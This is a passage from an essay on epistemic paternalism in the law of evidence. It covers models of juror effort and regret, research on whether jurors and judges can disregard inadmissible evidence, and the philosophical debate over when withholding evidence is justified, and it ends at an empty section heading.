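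In their example, a juror has to decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Before seeing any evidence, he thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. He loses 100 units if his verdict is wrong and nothing if it is right. He can study two items of evidence, and his effort is measured on the same scale. The easy item takes 5 units of effort and reveals whether the speed was between 0 and 20. The hard one takes 35 and reveals whether it was between 10 and 50. Society wants a correct verdict and doesn't care about his effort.

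| What the juror studies | Chance of a wrong verdict | Society's payoff | Juror's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 50% | −50 | −50 |
| Easy item only | 30% | −30 | −35 |
| Hard item only | 10% | −10 | −45 |
| Both items | 0% | 0 | −40 |

In four cases out of five, the easy item shows that the speed was above 20. The juror then rules that the car was going faster than 50 and is wrong three times in eight, which gives the 30% overall chance of a wrong verdict. Society would like him to study both items, but he does best for himself by studying only the easy one. If the judge excludes the easy item, the juror's best remaining choice is to study the hard one, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30% to 10%.

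This result depends on how much effort the hard item takes to study. If it took less than 30 units, the juror would study both items when both were admitted, and excluding the easy one would introduce errors. If it took more than 40, he would study nothing and guess once the easy item was excluded. Exclusion helps only if the effort required is between 30 and 40 units, and a judge would have to know that it is.

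In this model, better evidence can make verdicts less accurate. If the easy item reveals only whether the speed was between 0 and 10, the juror learns so little from it that he finds it worthwhile to study the hard item too, and he always reaches the right verdict. If the easy item is improved to cover speeds up to 20 again, he stops after reading it. The judge should then exclude it, and even then the juror will be wrong 10% of the time. A jury able to extract more from the easy item may also stop there, so a judge may have to exclude more evidence from a competent jury than from a less competent one. We would expect the reverse if judges excluded evidence only to protect people from their own mistakes.

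Lester and colleagues also find that excluding evidence can't help if all of it is complementary, meaning that each item is worth more when jurors have the others, and if studying several items together is no more tiring than studying them separately. Their example is whether an American belongs to the Yakuza, the Japanese mafia, some of whose members cut off a little finger as a penance. Japanese ancestry or a missing finger proves almost nothing alone, but together they are some evidence of membership. Toll records and a parking ticket that both place a car in New York are substitutes, because each makes the other less useful. Each side in a trial tends to offer evidence that fits together into a story, but items in one side's story may be substitutes for items in the other's, and then excluding part of a story can be best. No general rule about a type of evidence can account for this,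 so the three economists favour broad discretion for judges.

They deny that a judge who excludes evidence for this reason is acting paternalistically, because she is getting jurors to work harder on society's behalf. But she still meets Ahlstrom-Vij's three conditions if she limits the jurors' inquiry, without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. The psychological studies they cite support the assumption that people ration mental effort, but don't show that jurors who lose an easy piece of evidence will turn to a hard one. The model also doesn't fit evidence that people can't help taking in, such as a gruesome photograph.

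### Pursuing another aim

Jurors may judge the probability of guilt correctly and still convict too readily, as Souter feared in *Old Chief*. In Good's terms, these jurors maximise expected utility, but they use different utilities from those the law prescribes.

Lempert describes the problem with a regret matrix, a table of how much a juror would regret each verdict if she learned the truth. Suppose she would regret convicting an innocent person ten times as much as acquitting a guilty one, and would not regret a correct verdict. She will minimise her expected regret by convicting only if the probability of guilt is above 91%. Then she learns that the defendant committed an earlier crime and escaped punishment. In Lempert's illustration, she now regrets a wrongful conviction only half as much. She would also feel a little regret at acquitting him if he were innocent, because he would again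 go unpunished. Her threshold drops to 82%. If she correctly puts the probability of his guilt at 86%, she will now convict him.

Excluding evidence of the earlier crime restores her original threshold, but it may not make her beliefs more accurate. If that evidence does raise the probability of guilt from 75% to 86%, excluding it makes her estimate less accurate, even though her verdict is the one the law requires. This justification for exclusion is therefore only loosely epistemic.

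The argument about regret also applies to irrelevant facts, because they can change what a juror regrets. Lempert explains the rule on liability insurance this way. It supports excluding strong evidence more readily than the argument about overweighting does. If an item makes a juror regret both kinds of mistake equally, her threshold falls to 50%, and Lempert thinks a judge can be justified in excluding highly prejudicial evidence even if its value is substantial. He admits he is relying on hunches about jurors, some of whom may set their preferences aside and follow the judge's instructions.

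Judges can also have aims other than accuracy. Imwinkelried argues that the word "prejudice" in Rule 403 covers only dangers to fact-finding, so a judge can't use the rule to keep out good evidence in order to encourage plea bargaining.

### Counting the same information twice

A juror can weigh each item of evidence correctly and still go wrong when she combines them. In another of Lempert's examples, the odds that a defendant committed a murder are 1 to 100 before the prosecutor proves that his thumbprint was on the gun. The print is 500 times as likely to be there if he is guilty, so the odds become 5 to 1. The prosecutor then proves that his index fingerprint was there too. Considered alone, this print would also be 500 times as likely if he is guilty, and a juror who multiplies again will reach odds of 2,500 to 1. But the thumbprint has already shown that he handled the gun, and anyone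 who handles a gun is likely to leave more than one print. Given the first print, the second is about equally likely whether or not he is guilty, so the odds should stay close to 5 to 1.

Witnesses can overlap in the same way. If four members of a family feuding with the defendant all say they saw him steal a car, the fourth adds little to the first. Four strangers add much more, even if one is near-sighted, one caught only a glimpse and another has a poor memory for faces, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake for different reasons.

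Lawyers can point out an overlap when both items are before the jury. A criminal record is harder to deal with because it may have influenced the case before the trial began. Police often look first at people with records for similar crimes, and may have their photographs to show to witnesses. Jurors reasonably assume that the police had some reason to arrest the defendant, and in the little research Lempert had, some began with odds of guilt as high as 1 to 1. If the record helped bring about the arrest, jurors who have already counted the arrest against the defendant will count part of the record twice when the prosecutor reads it out. Nobody can say how large that part is, so Lempert thinks it makes sense to exclude such evidence by a general rule rather than case by case. The same overlap could arise for a judge who reads about a defendant's convictions and then sees a risk score that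 a program calculated partly from them.

### What a curator has to know

Anyone who withholds evidence to make a decision more accurate has to estimate how strong that evidence really is, and small errors can matter. In the burglary case, where the other evidence gave odds of 3 to 1, exclusion was right because the prior conviction had a true ratio of 2. If the true ratio were 3.5, the correct probability of guilt would be 91%, and exclusion would lead to a wrongful acquittal. Courts rarely have such figures. Lempert thinks the heroin example should be described as "relevance unknown", since nobody has good data on how often addicts commit assaults. He suggests that lawyers who can't agree on a ratio may still agree on limits. The exact figures don't matter if the argument for exclusion works even with the least favourable values that anyone seriously proposes.

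The curator also has to predict how much weight this particular person will give the item. If the jurors in the same case would treat the conviction as a ratio of 2.5 instead of 6, they would put the probability of guilt at 88% and acquit without the curator's help. Work on AI advice shows that an average tendency is a poor guide to individual decisions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate how well a perfectly rational person would do by choosing between a human's answer and an AI's in each case, and treat this as the upper limit for real people. They attribute part of the shortfall to people following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to people following it in the wrong cases. Hiding advice at random might make people follow it less often, but it wouldn't help them tell good advice from bad.

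Finally, the effect of an item depends on the other evidence, which a trial judge may not have heard yet when she rules. If there is little other evidence, the item is more useful to the jury, but misreading it also does more damage. Jurors may need one item to make sense of another, as Joshi points out. They may also draw conclusions from an item's absence, as Souter warned. Lempert imagines a murder by shotgun in a town where 99% of residents have access to one. Proof that the defendant has access adds almost nothing to the case against him, but a juror who expected to hear it may infer from its absence that he has none, and acquit. All the calculations above assume that jurors who don't receive an item reason as if it had never existed.

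## Do jurors and judges misuse the evidence that the rules exclude?

Evidence that a judge has ruled inadmissible still influences jurors who have heard it, and often judges too. Experiments support this well, but they give much weaker support to the claim that jurors weigh such evidence too heavily, which the accuracy argument for exclusion requires. If jurors convict more burglary defendants when they know about an old burglary conviction, they may still be weighing it correctly, because evidence that doubles the odds of guilt should make them more likely to convict.

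In *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence*, Allen and Leiter (2001) evaluate each rule separately. Like Goldman, they ask whether it makes jurors more likely to reach true beliefs about the disputed facts, and they think only empirical research can answer that question. They also adopt Goldman's principle that advice about reasoning must allow for what people can do, which implies that a court shouldn't rely on jurors to ignore what they have heard if jurors can't.

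### Telling jurors to ignore what they have heard

American courts usually presume that jurors follow a judge's instructions. But in 1949 Justice Jackson, who wrote the *Michelson* opinion, called it a "naive assumption" that instructions could overcome prejudice, and said all practising lawyers knew it to be "unmitigated fiction".

Most of the research uses mock jurors, who read or watch a trial and give a verdict that affects nobody. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it didn't remove the effect. According to *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), Steblay and colleagues concluded that general limiting instructions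 are inadequate. The pooled result is an average, so it is a weak guide to how one gruesome photograph would affect one jury.

A lawyer who objects to evidence and loses may be worse off than one who doesn't object. Steblay and colleagues found that when lawyers disputed an item and the judge then admitted it, the dispute made the item more prominent to jurors.

Jurors may be more likely to disregard excluded evidence if the judge gives a reason, and the kind of reason seems to matter. In 1997 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers varied the reason a judge gave for excluding a wiretap recording. Mock jurors disregarded the recording when the judge said it was unreliable, but not when he said the police had obtained it illegally. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, cite this study as evidence that jurors respond to the reason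 for a ruling rather than the ruling itself.

This makes it hard to blame the failures on an inability to disregard evidence, because jurors did disregard the recording when doing so seemed likely to produce the right verdict. An illegal recording is as informative as a legal one, so jurors who used it were probably putting accuracy ahead of a rule that serves another purpose.

The result is only somewhat encouraging for rules that do serve accuracy. Jurors can easily accept that a doubtful recording proves little, but a burglary conviction is genuine, and a judge who tells jurors to ignore it because they would overrate it is asking them to accept a criticism of their own judgement. Research on confessions is also mixed. In some experiments a confession raises the conviction rate whether or not the police coerced it, while in others mock jurors discount a coerced one.

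A limiting instruction, unlike an instruction to disregard, lets jurors use evidence for one purpose but not another. They may count a burglar's record against his honesty, for example, but not as a sign that he did it again. Most people would find it hard to keep these two uses apart. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Doob and Kirshenbaum in which previous convictions made mock jurors significantly more likely to find a defendant guilty despite such an instruction. Even so, appeals courts repeatedly approve instructions to disregard as a sufficient safeguard for defendants, as *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* points out.

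### Judges who have to ignore evidence

The Supreme Court presumes that a judge who sits without a jury ignores evidence she has excluded. Wistrich and colleagues tested this presumption on 265 judges at five judicial education conferences.

They gave each judge several short written cases. For each case, a control group read only the facts that a court could consider. Other judges also read something that the law required them to ignore, and in most cases they first had to rule on whether it was admissible. Both groups then decided the same question. Where judges ruled on admissibility, the last column of the table counts only those who excluded the item.

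| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
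| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a defendant revealed under a cooperation deal | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| What the police found in a car | Found grounds for the search | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a request for a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% |

The settlement case concerned a teacher who had lost an arm when a delivery truck hit him. Although the researchers reminded the judges that settlement talks were inadmissible, the sums mentioned in them still raised or lowered the awards. The averages overstate the effect on a typical judge. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. Damages for pain are also a noisy measure. The average awards in the two control groups differed by almost $600,000 on practically the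 same facts, though the researchers did not consider that gap statistically reliable.

In the sentencing case, all twelve control judges in the analysis gave the shortest sentence in the guideline range. The other judges learned from the defendant's cooperation that he had helped make drugs in a way that endangered a 15-year-old girl. Thirteen of them refused to use this information to raise the offence level, but seven of those thirteen still gave him more than the minimum sentence.

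The result for the fraud convictions is the weakest of the six. The 12% difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the researchers couldn't tell why it arose. The judges may have thought that a former swindler was exaggerating his pain, or they may have disliked giving money to a man who had robbed pensioners.

Leaving out the judges who admitted an item could distort these comparisons, but it doesn't seem to explain the largest differences. In the sexual assault case, 13 of the 48 judges who read about the complainant's past admitted the evidence, and only one of those 13 convicted. Counting all 48 judges lowers the conviction rate from 20% to 17%, further from the control group's 49%.

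Judges did much better with the search and the confession. The confession was powerful evidence because the suspect described details of the robbery that the police hadn't told him, yet it barely changed the conviction rate. The samples were, however, too small to rule out a modest effect. For the search, the researchers calculated an 87% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points but only about a 21% chance of detecting one of 10 points.

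It is unclear why judges could ignore these two items but not the others. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take constitutional rights more seriously, because judges have no obvious reason to care less about attorney-client privilege. They tentatively suggest that judges are more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. A guilty verdict or a finding that a search was lawful can easily lead to an appeal, while an acquittal can't. Because the study covered only seven kinds of information, many other explanations would fit as well.

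It is plausible that the judges in the sexual assault case could have ignored the evidence but used it because they thought justice required it. That explanation doesn't fit the settlement case, where the judges would have had to think that justice called for less money after a low demand and more after a high one.

The results, like those of an earlier experiment by Landsman and Rakos, weaken the usual assumption that only juries need protection. Landsman and Rakos told judges and ordinary adults about repairs that a defendant had made after an accident. The two groups reacted similarly, although the judges knew that a colleague had ruled the repairs inadmissible. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that exclusion works best if one person screens the evidence and another decides the case. They recommend having different judges run settlement talks and trials. They also prefer clear rules to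 flexible standards like Rule 403, because a flexible standard encourages lawyers to show the judge doubtful material in the hope that she will admit it.

### Influence and excessive influence

Most of these experiments compare decisions made with an item of evidence to decisions made without it. This is the right way to test whether people obey a rule, but it doesn't show whether they overrate the evidence, because it includes no standard for how much the evidence should have affected their decisions.

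The plaintiff claimed that a film studio had agreed to credit him as a producer, but on the tape of his private talk with his lawyer, he said he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Judges who heard this were much less inclined to believe his claim, as they should have been. They broke the privilege but probably got closer to the truth. Judges who excluded the confession obeyed the rule, but 79% of them acquitted a man who had almost certainly committed the robbery. Both rules exist for reasons other than accuracy, so neither result shows that judges reason badly about evidence.

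The sexual history evidence is a closer test of a rule meant to improve accuracy, because one reason for excluding such evidence is that fact-finders rely on stereotypes. But people disagree about how much it proves about consent. Wistrich and colleagues note that it could even help the complainant, since a woman who has had many casual encounters without ever accusing anyone might be more believable when she does.

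The size of a change in verdicts is also a poor measure of how much anyone's beliefs changed. The share of judges who convicted fell by 29 points, but a drop of two or three points in their estimates of the probability of guilt could have caused this if many of them had been only just sure enough to convict. Conversely, an item of evidence may greatly change jurors' confidence without changing any verdicts if the case is very strong.

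It is easiest to show that people give information too much weight when the information is worthless. People's estimates tend to drift towards any number they have just heard, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, participants gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature if researchers first asked whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit. That number deserved no weight, so any influence was too much. A real settlement demand can be informative, since it may reflect how badly the plaintiff thinks he is hurt, but it is hard to believe that a $10 million opening demand deserved to nearly triple the average award.

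The right weight for a criminal record depends on how often guilty and innocent defendants have one, and comparing verdicts can't reveal that. Even when jurors overrate a piece of evidence, hiding it brings them closer to the right level of confidence only if they overrate it by a wide margin. In *Evidence Law and the Jury*, Dufraimont (2008) finds that social science does not support the view that juries are generally incompetent, but does show that they struggle with particular types of evidence. A rule that aims to prevent jury error therefore needs support from research on the kind of evidence it excludes.

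### Criminal records in real trials

Mock trials leave out features of real trials that might affect the results. Participants usually see a shortened case, and their answers don't send anyone to prison. Many also never deliberate, and Wistrich and colleagues cite some research in which juries that deliberated were less likely than individual jurors to let inadmissible testimony affect the verdict. Knowing that the verdict has real consequences could make jurors more careful, or more reluctant to free someone they believe is guilty.

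Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans examined the effect of criminal records in real trials, and their Cornell colleague Sherry Colb summarises the results in *Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (2009). The prospect of jurors hearing about a record deters defendants from testifying. A record also makes juries significantly more willing to convict in marginal cases. But it doesn't affect how believable jurors find the defendant, even though the rules usually admit it only as evidence of credibility.

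If this is right, jurors use the record in a way the judge has told them not to. We still don't know whether they also give it too much weight. An effect confined to close cases doesn't settle this, because a record would decide close cases more often than lopsided ones whether jurors overrated it or weighed it correctly.

*The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths* (Laudan and Allen, 2011) questions how much a criminal record harms a defendant at trial. It uses National Center for State Courts data on 358 criminal jury trials in four urban jurisdictions. Juries acquitted 20.3% of the defendants whose previous crimes they had heard about and 23.9% of those whose previous crimes they had not. A known record therefore doesn't guarantee a conviction, and the difference of 3.6 percentage points is much smaller than "devastating" suggests.

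These figures do not measure what would happen if a court told a given jury about a defendant's record, because defendants largely determine whether the jury learns of it by choosing whether to testify. Those who testify risk having the prosecutor reveal their records. FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense* reports Eisenberg and Hans's finding that juries were extremely unlikely to learn the record of a defendant who did not testify. Comparing known records with hidden ones therefore largely means comparing defendants who gave their side of the story with defendants who didn't.

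Drawing on data from real trials and an experiment with 400 mock jurors, Bellin's *The Silence Penalty* concludes that jurors infer guilt when a defendant doesn't testify, and that this harms the defendant about as much as a criminal record does. If so, acquittal rates in the two groups could be close even though a record and silence each do serious damage, which would fit the small difference that Laudan and Allen report. Judges may also exclude the most inflammatory records, in which case the admitted ones would be less harmful than the excluded ones would have been.

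Laudan and Allen write that there is abundant evidence that previous convictions weigh heavily in jurors' decisions, but they object to the rules on character evidence. In *Michelson*, Justice Jackson warned that pulling "one misshapen stone" out of this body of law would probably upset its balance. Laudan and Allen argue for removing the stone.

Deciding whether to testify is hardest for innocent defendants with criminal records. Of the defendants with previous convictions whom DNA evidence later cleared, 91% had not testified at trial, compared with 55% of defendants with records in a four-county sample of criminal cases. Lawyers for the cleared defendants mostly attributed their clients' silence to fear that jurors would hear about the earlier crimes. A rule that admits past convictions to test a witness's honesty can therefore deprive the jury of an honest witness's testimony.

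Comparing real jury verdicts with the verdicts judges would have reached can't show who was right, because nobody knows whether the defendant was guilty. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, found that trial judges agreed with juries at essentially the same rate as in a famous study from the 1950s. In cases that the judge considered weak, juries convicted more often than judges would have. This may not mean that jurors overrated the evidence, since a judge who finds a case weak will be inclined to acquit, and the results depend partly on whether the judge or the jury rates the strength of the evidence.

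### Jurors who notice a gap

Souter worried in *Old Chief* that jurors would wonder what the court was keeping from them. Bellin's results suggest that this is a real danger when the defendant doesn't testify. A juror who wonders why a burglary defendant stayed silent may even guess that he has a record, and exclusion then leaves her with a suspicion that his lawyer has no good way to answer.

Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar (2001) studied recordings of real civil juries deliberating in Arizona and found that jurors often brought up insurance, although the rules had largely kept it out of the trials. Most adults know that drivers and businesses carry insurance, so jurors can think of it even when the court prevents lawyers from mentioning a policy.

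Hiding information can work better if jurors have no reason to think of it. Diamond and Jonathan Casper (1992) tested this with a price-fixing case. Under American antitrust law, the court triples the damages the jury awards, and lawyers normally don't tell jurors so. Mock jurors who learned about the tripling awarded less, presumably because they thought the plaintiff would otherwise get too much. Lower awards would defeat the purpose of the law, which is to make price-fixing cost more than the harm it causes. Few jurors would suspect the rule unless told, so they are unlikely to notice that something has been left out.

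A judge could instead bring up insurance herself and explain why it shouldn't affect the verdict. Jurors seem to comply better with an instruction when they hear a reason for it, so this may work better than silence if they would have discussed insurance anyway. But if none of them would have thought of it, the explanation might prompt them to consider it.

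## Is evidence withheld for the decision-maker's own good?

Courts withhold evidence from jurors mainly for the sake of defendants, victims and the public, who have to live with the verdict. Some exclusionary rules still override jurors' judgment to make their beliefs more accurate, and those rules count as epistemic paternalism even though jurors aren't the main beneficiaries. The usual objection to paternalism, that people should be free to run their own affairs, doesn't fit jurors well because their verdict mainly affects other people.

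### Protecting the defendant

A seat belt law is paternalistic because it protects the drivers it restricts, whereas a hospital rule that surgeons must check each patient's name before operating protects the patients. Excluding a burglary defendant's old conviction looks more like the hospital rule. If jurors overrate the conviction and find an innocent man guilty, he goes to prison and the real burglar stays free, while the jurors may never learn of their mistake.

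Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, calls epistemic paternalism direct if it benefits the person whose inquiry someone interferes with, and indirect if it benefits somebody else. She calls it mixed if the interferer also has reasons that aren't epistemic. Her example of a mixed case is withholding evidence from a jury. She suggests the main reason may be justice, which benefits society as a whole, including the jurors.

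In *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, Croce (2020) gives an example from hiring. Kate and Jerry are shortlisting candidates for twenty jobs, and Kate knows that Jerry has a bias against women that he can't see. She gives him CVs without the candidates' personal details. Croce says that even if Kate has no business improving Jerry's beliefs for his own good, she may well be entitled to protect the candidates' right to a fair assessment. A defendant's claim to a fair assessment by a juror is at least as strong as the candidates' claim.

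But a judge who excludes the conviction protects the defendant by overriding the jurors' judgment so that they will assess his guilt more accurately. Bullock's version of the improvement condition covers anyone who interferes to make people epistemically better off, "exclusively or not", so a judge who also has other purposes can still meet it. Jackson suggests that the condition concerns the interferer's motivating reason, the fact for which she acts. This reading is easier to apply to a judge than to a rule, since the many people who helped make the Federal Rules may have acted for different reasons.

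Some rules protect defendants without making jurors' beliefs more accurate. In *Old Chief*, Souter feared that jurors might convict a man for being a bad person. A judge who withholds his criminal record for that reason is protecting him from the jurors' desire to punish him, and her ruling may leave their beliefs less accurate.

Protecting defendants also explains the character rule better than the hearsay rule. The character rule lets a defendant offer evidence of his own good character, but the hearsay rule applies to both sides. Suppose the neighbour told the officer that the man at the window was much shorter than the defendant, and then moved abroad. The hearsay rule may keep that statement from the jury too, so its supporters need to argue that it makes verdicts more accurate in general.

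### Explanations that don't need a weak juror

Some legal scholars defend excluding evidence without assuming that jurors reason badly. In a 1988 article, Dale Nance argued that many rules of evidence are better understood as pressing the parties to bring the best evidence they reasonably can. Lawyers choose what to offer and want to win, so a prosecutor may prefer to have a confident police officer repeat what a neighbour said, because the neighbour is hesitant and had been drinking that night. If the court excludes the officer's account, the prosecutor has a reason to call the neighbour. Even jurors who weigh everything perfectly would learn more from hearing the neighbour questioned than from hearing the officer quote him.

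Nance's theory fits the hearsay exceptions that apply only if the speaker can't come to court. It fits less well with the exceptions for business records and for things people say in the shock of an event, which apply even if the speaker could testify. It also doesn't fit the burglar's conviction well, because the prosecutor isn't offering the record in place of better evidence and would produce fingerprints as well if he had any.

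A rule of this kind still limits what jurors hear, without consulting them, to make their verdict more accurate. It may therefore meet Ahlstrom-Vij's three conditions for epistemic paternalism, as did the rule that Lester and colleagues proposed for jurors who ration their effort. This suggests the definition is too broad. Nance's judge distrusts the lawyers, so Goldman's comparison with parents who put dangerous toys out of reach doesn't describe how she treats the jury.

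Chris Sanchirico, who studies law and economics, argued in 2001 that the character rule is about how people behave before there is any trial. The threat of punishment deters a crime only to the extent that committing it makes punishment more likely. A burglary leaves traces such as fingerprints and stolen goods, but a man's old conviction exists whether or not he commits the burglary.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a man with a record has a 50% chance of conviction if he commits a burglary and a 2% chance of being wrongly convicted of someone else's burglary if he doesn't. Staying honest lowers his risk by 48 percentage points. If juries hear about records, the two chances might rise to 56% and 12%. More guilty men with records are then convicted, but staying honest lowers this man's risk by only 44 points, so the threat of conviction deters him less. This could happen even if jurors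 gave his record the weight it deserved.

The incentive is reversed for someone with no record, who has an extra reason to avoid a first conviction if it will count against him at every later trial. The argument also assumes that would-be burglars have some idea of what juries hear. Still, Sanchirico's theory can explain why a court might exclude a record that jurors would use well, which the usual defence of the character rule can't.

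The rule against illegally obtained evidence doesn't depend on jurors reasoning badly either, since its purpose is to deter police misconduct. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use drugs that officers had found while reasonably relying on a defective warrant, because excluding the drugs would have deterred little misconduct. If the rule's purpose had been to protect jurors from error, the officers' good faith would have made no difference.

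Allen and Leiter similarly write that Rules 407 to 411 serve policies such as reducing accidents and avoiding litigation, so it makes no sense to ask whether they lead jurors to truer beliefs. Rule 411, on insurance, may not belong in this group, since it is usually defended on grounds of accuracy.

### Goldman's questions about the controller

Rules that override jurors' judgment for the sake of accuracy need a justification, which for Goldman depends partly on who is in control. According to Bernal and Axtell, he accepted that whether epistemic paternalism is legitimate depends on the status and power of the controller, the scope of the control and the rights of citizens. He also wrote that to justify any particular instance of it, "we must have grounds for taking the agent to be an expert".

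A trial judge has great power over what jurors hear, but only during one trial and on the questions it raises. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines the other extreme, a government with enough control over schools and news media to remove all misleading information from public life. Such control might make citizens' beliefs much more accurate, but he thinks we could still have very strong reasons not to let any government have it.

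Croce disputes the requirement of expertise. He reads Goldman as defining an expert as someone who has, or can find, true answers to the core questions of a field. Croce imagines a famous mathematician, Professor Everyt Solved, whose student is working through a long-solved problem to understand it properly. She stops at his desk and tells him the answer. She knows the subject far better than he does, but she hasn't considered what would help him, so her expertise doesn't justify the interference. By contrast, the recruiter with the anonymous CVs needs no more expertise in hiring than her colleague has, provided that she notices his bias and knows how to keep it from affecting his choices.

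Croce concludes that an interferer should be better placed than the other person on the point at issue, even if only by being free of a particular bias. She should decide by competent judgment rather than luck, and she should be sensitive to what the other person needs and can use. Trial judges meet these conditions unevenly. They know the law and have sat through many trials, but they rarely learn why juries decide as they do. The experiments by Wistrich and colleagues also suggest that judges share some of the weaknesses they are supposed to protect jurors from.

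### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism*, a chapter of his book, presents the practice as a way of coping with people's tendency to be both biased and overconfident. He holds that interferers are justified if they meet two conditions, which Croce quotes or reports:

- Burden of proof: they can argue from the available evidence that interfering in this way, rather than choosing one of the relevant alternatives, is "highly likely" to benefit everyone.
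- Alignment: their non-epistemic reasons either favour the interference too or are silent about it, meaning that none of them counts against it.

The word "everyone" makes the burden of proof hard to meet. Taken literally, it means Ahlstrom-Vij requires each person to end up epistemically better off, so leaving someone's beliefs exactly as good as they were isn't enough. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, takes "everyone" to mean everyone interfered with, which at a trial means the jurors. But Ahlstrom-Vij requires only good evidence that such a benefit is highly likely, so a policy can meet the condition when the interferers adopt it and still leave someone worse off.

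This is still hard to satisfy for a whole group. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 95% chance of benefiting, the chance that all of them would benefit is only 54%. Jurors who hear the same trial aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be higher. But a general rule excluding previous convictions covers thousands of trials, and in some of them jurors will fail to reach a correct verdict that they would have reached with the record. If "everyone" means every juror in every trial, hardly any rule of exclusion can meet the requirement.

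Croce explains that Ahlstrom-Vij has large-scale practices in mind and treats the likelihood as statistical. This suggests a more lenient reading, on which a rule passes if each juror can expect a more accurate verdict under it before she knows which case she will hear. Even on this reading, the character rule doesn't clearly pass. There is good evidence that criminal records influence jurors but little that they influence them too much, and those who want to exclude the records bear the burden of proof. Their case is slightly stronger because limiting instructions, one alternative to exclusion, work badly. Lempert's alternative, giving jurors the information they need to weigh the evidence properly, would need testing too.

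Croce thinks that interferers sometimes don't need statistics if they have robust reasons to believe that the particular people they interfere with will benefit. For example, a parent doesn't need a study to justify hiding a joke history book from a child. Croce's view suits a judge who excludes a single gruesome photograph under Rule 403, since she can look at the photograph and consider the rest of the case. Rule-makers who exclude a whole category of evidence in advance don't know the particular people affected, so they depend more on research.

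The alignment condition exists because epistemic gains are hard to weigh against losses of other kinds. It requires interferers to know only whether each reason counts for or against interfering. Bullock thinks this makes the condition too strict. In one of her examples, a pregnant woman named Daphne fears that her baby will have Tay-Sachs, a serious inherited disease, and puts the risk at up to 25%. Her doctor has a test result that rules out the disease, but Daphne has decided she doesn't want to know. Her wish is a reason against telling her, so the alignment condition forbids telling her, even though the news would end months of needless worry. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that such exceptions exist but thinks they are unusual.

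Bullock argues that there is always a reason against interfering with someone for her own good, because doing so violates her personal sovereignty, her right to make the decisions that mainly affect herself. This part of the objection doesn't carry over to juries, since a verdict mainly affects other people. But there can be other reasons against excluding evidence, such as a victim's interest in seeing a guilty man convicted, or respect for jurors who must take responsibility for sending someone to prison. Any such reason, however weak, breaks the alignment of reasons that Ahlstrom-Vij requires. Under Rule 403, judges instead do the weighing that he hoped to avoid.

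### Is a better belief worth the interference?

Bullock's main objection is that defenders of epistemic paternalism haven't explained why better beliefs are valuable enough to justify it. If they answer that true beliefs make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it makes no more sense as a separate project than paternalism about dental health. They would also have to accept interference that makes people's beliefs worse whenever that is good for them. Bullock's examples include doctors who deceive patients with placebos and officials who exaggerate the dangers of drugs.

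They might say instead that true beliefs are valuable whether or not they improve anyone's life, but then they have to show that this value can outweigh personal sovereignty. Bullock imagines someone who plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, so that you learn some quantum mechanics, a subject that doesn't interest you and won't affect your life. You know more, but you have been wronged. She thinks you could fairly complain even if you had wanted to learn the subject. She admits the objection isn't devastating, since someone may yet explain how much weight epistemic value carries.

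She criticizes interference with competent people for their own epistemic good, so her criticism largely doesn't apply to courts. An accurate verdict matters because a defendant's liberty depends on it, regardless of whether it benefits the jurors. But courts face a version of the problem about placebos. If accurate beliefs matter at a trial only as a means to justice, a court may prefer to keep jurors ignorant when that serves the law better. American courts accept this in price-fixing cases, where lawyers normally don't tell jurors that the court will triple the damages.

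Croce replies to Bullock with a different idea of autonomy, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg treats autonomy as a condition that people can have to varying degrees and that includes the ability to make rational choices. Croce's example is Sarah, who grew up in a village where everyone believed in conspiracy theories about the CIA. She has asked her friend Mary not to discuss the subject. Mary invites her to dinner anyway and shows her the evidence against the theories and articles on how closed communities sustain such beliefs. Croce thinks Mary is justified because Sarah becomes better able to run her own life, even if the discovery makes her unhappy. He agrees with Bullock that playing physics lectures to a sleeping person is wrong, because it doesn't make that person better able to run their life.

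But if Sarah needed Mary's help to become autonomous, she may not have been competent to direct her own inquiry, and Bullock's dilemma was never meant to cover people who aren't competent. Croce recognises this and thinks the interference is justified either way. His reply also gives little support for excluding evidence at trial. Mary leaves Sarah better equipped to judge the next conspiracy theory, whereas a juror who never hears about the burglar's record becomes no better at weighing criminal records. Croce's remark about the job candidates' right to a fair assessment is a better defence of exclusion.

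### What a controller may not know

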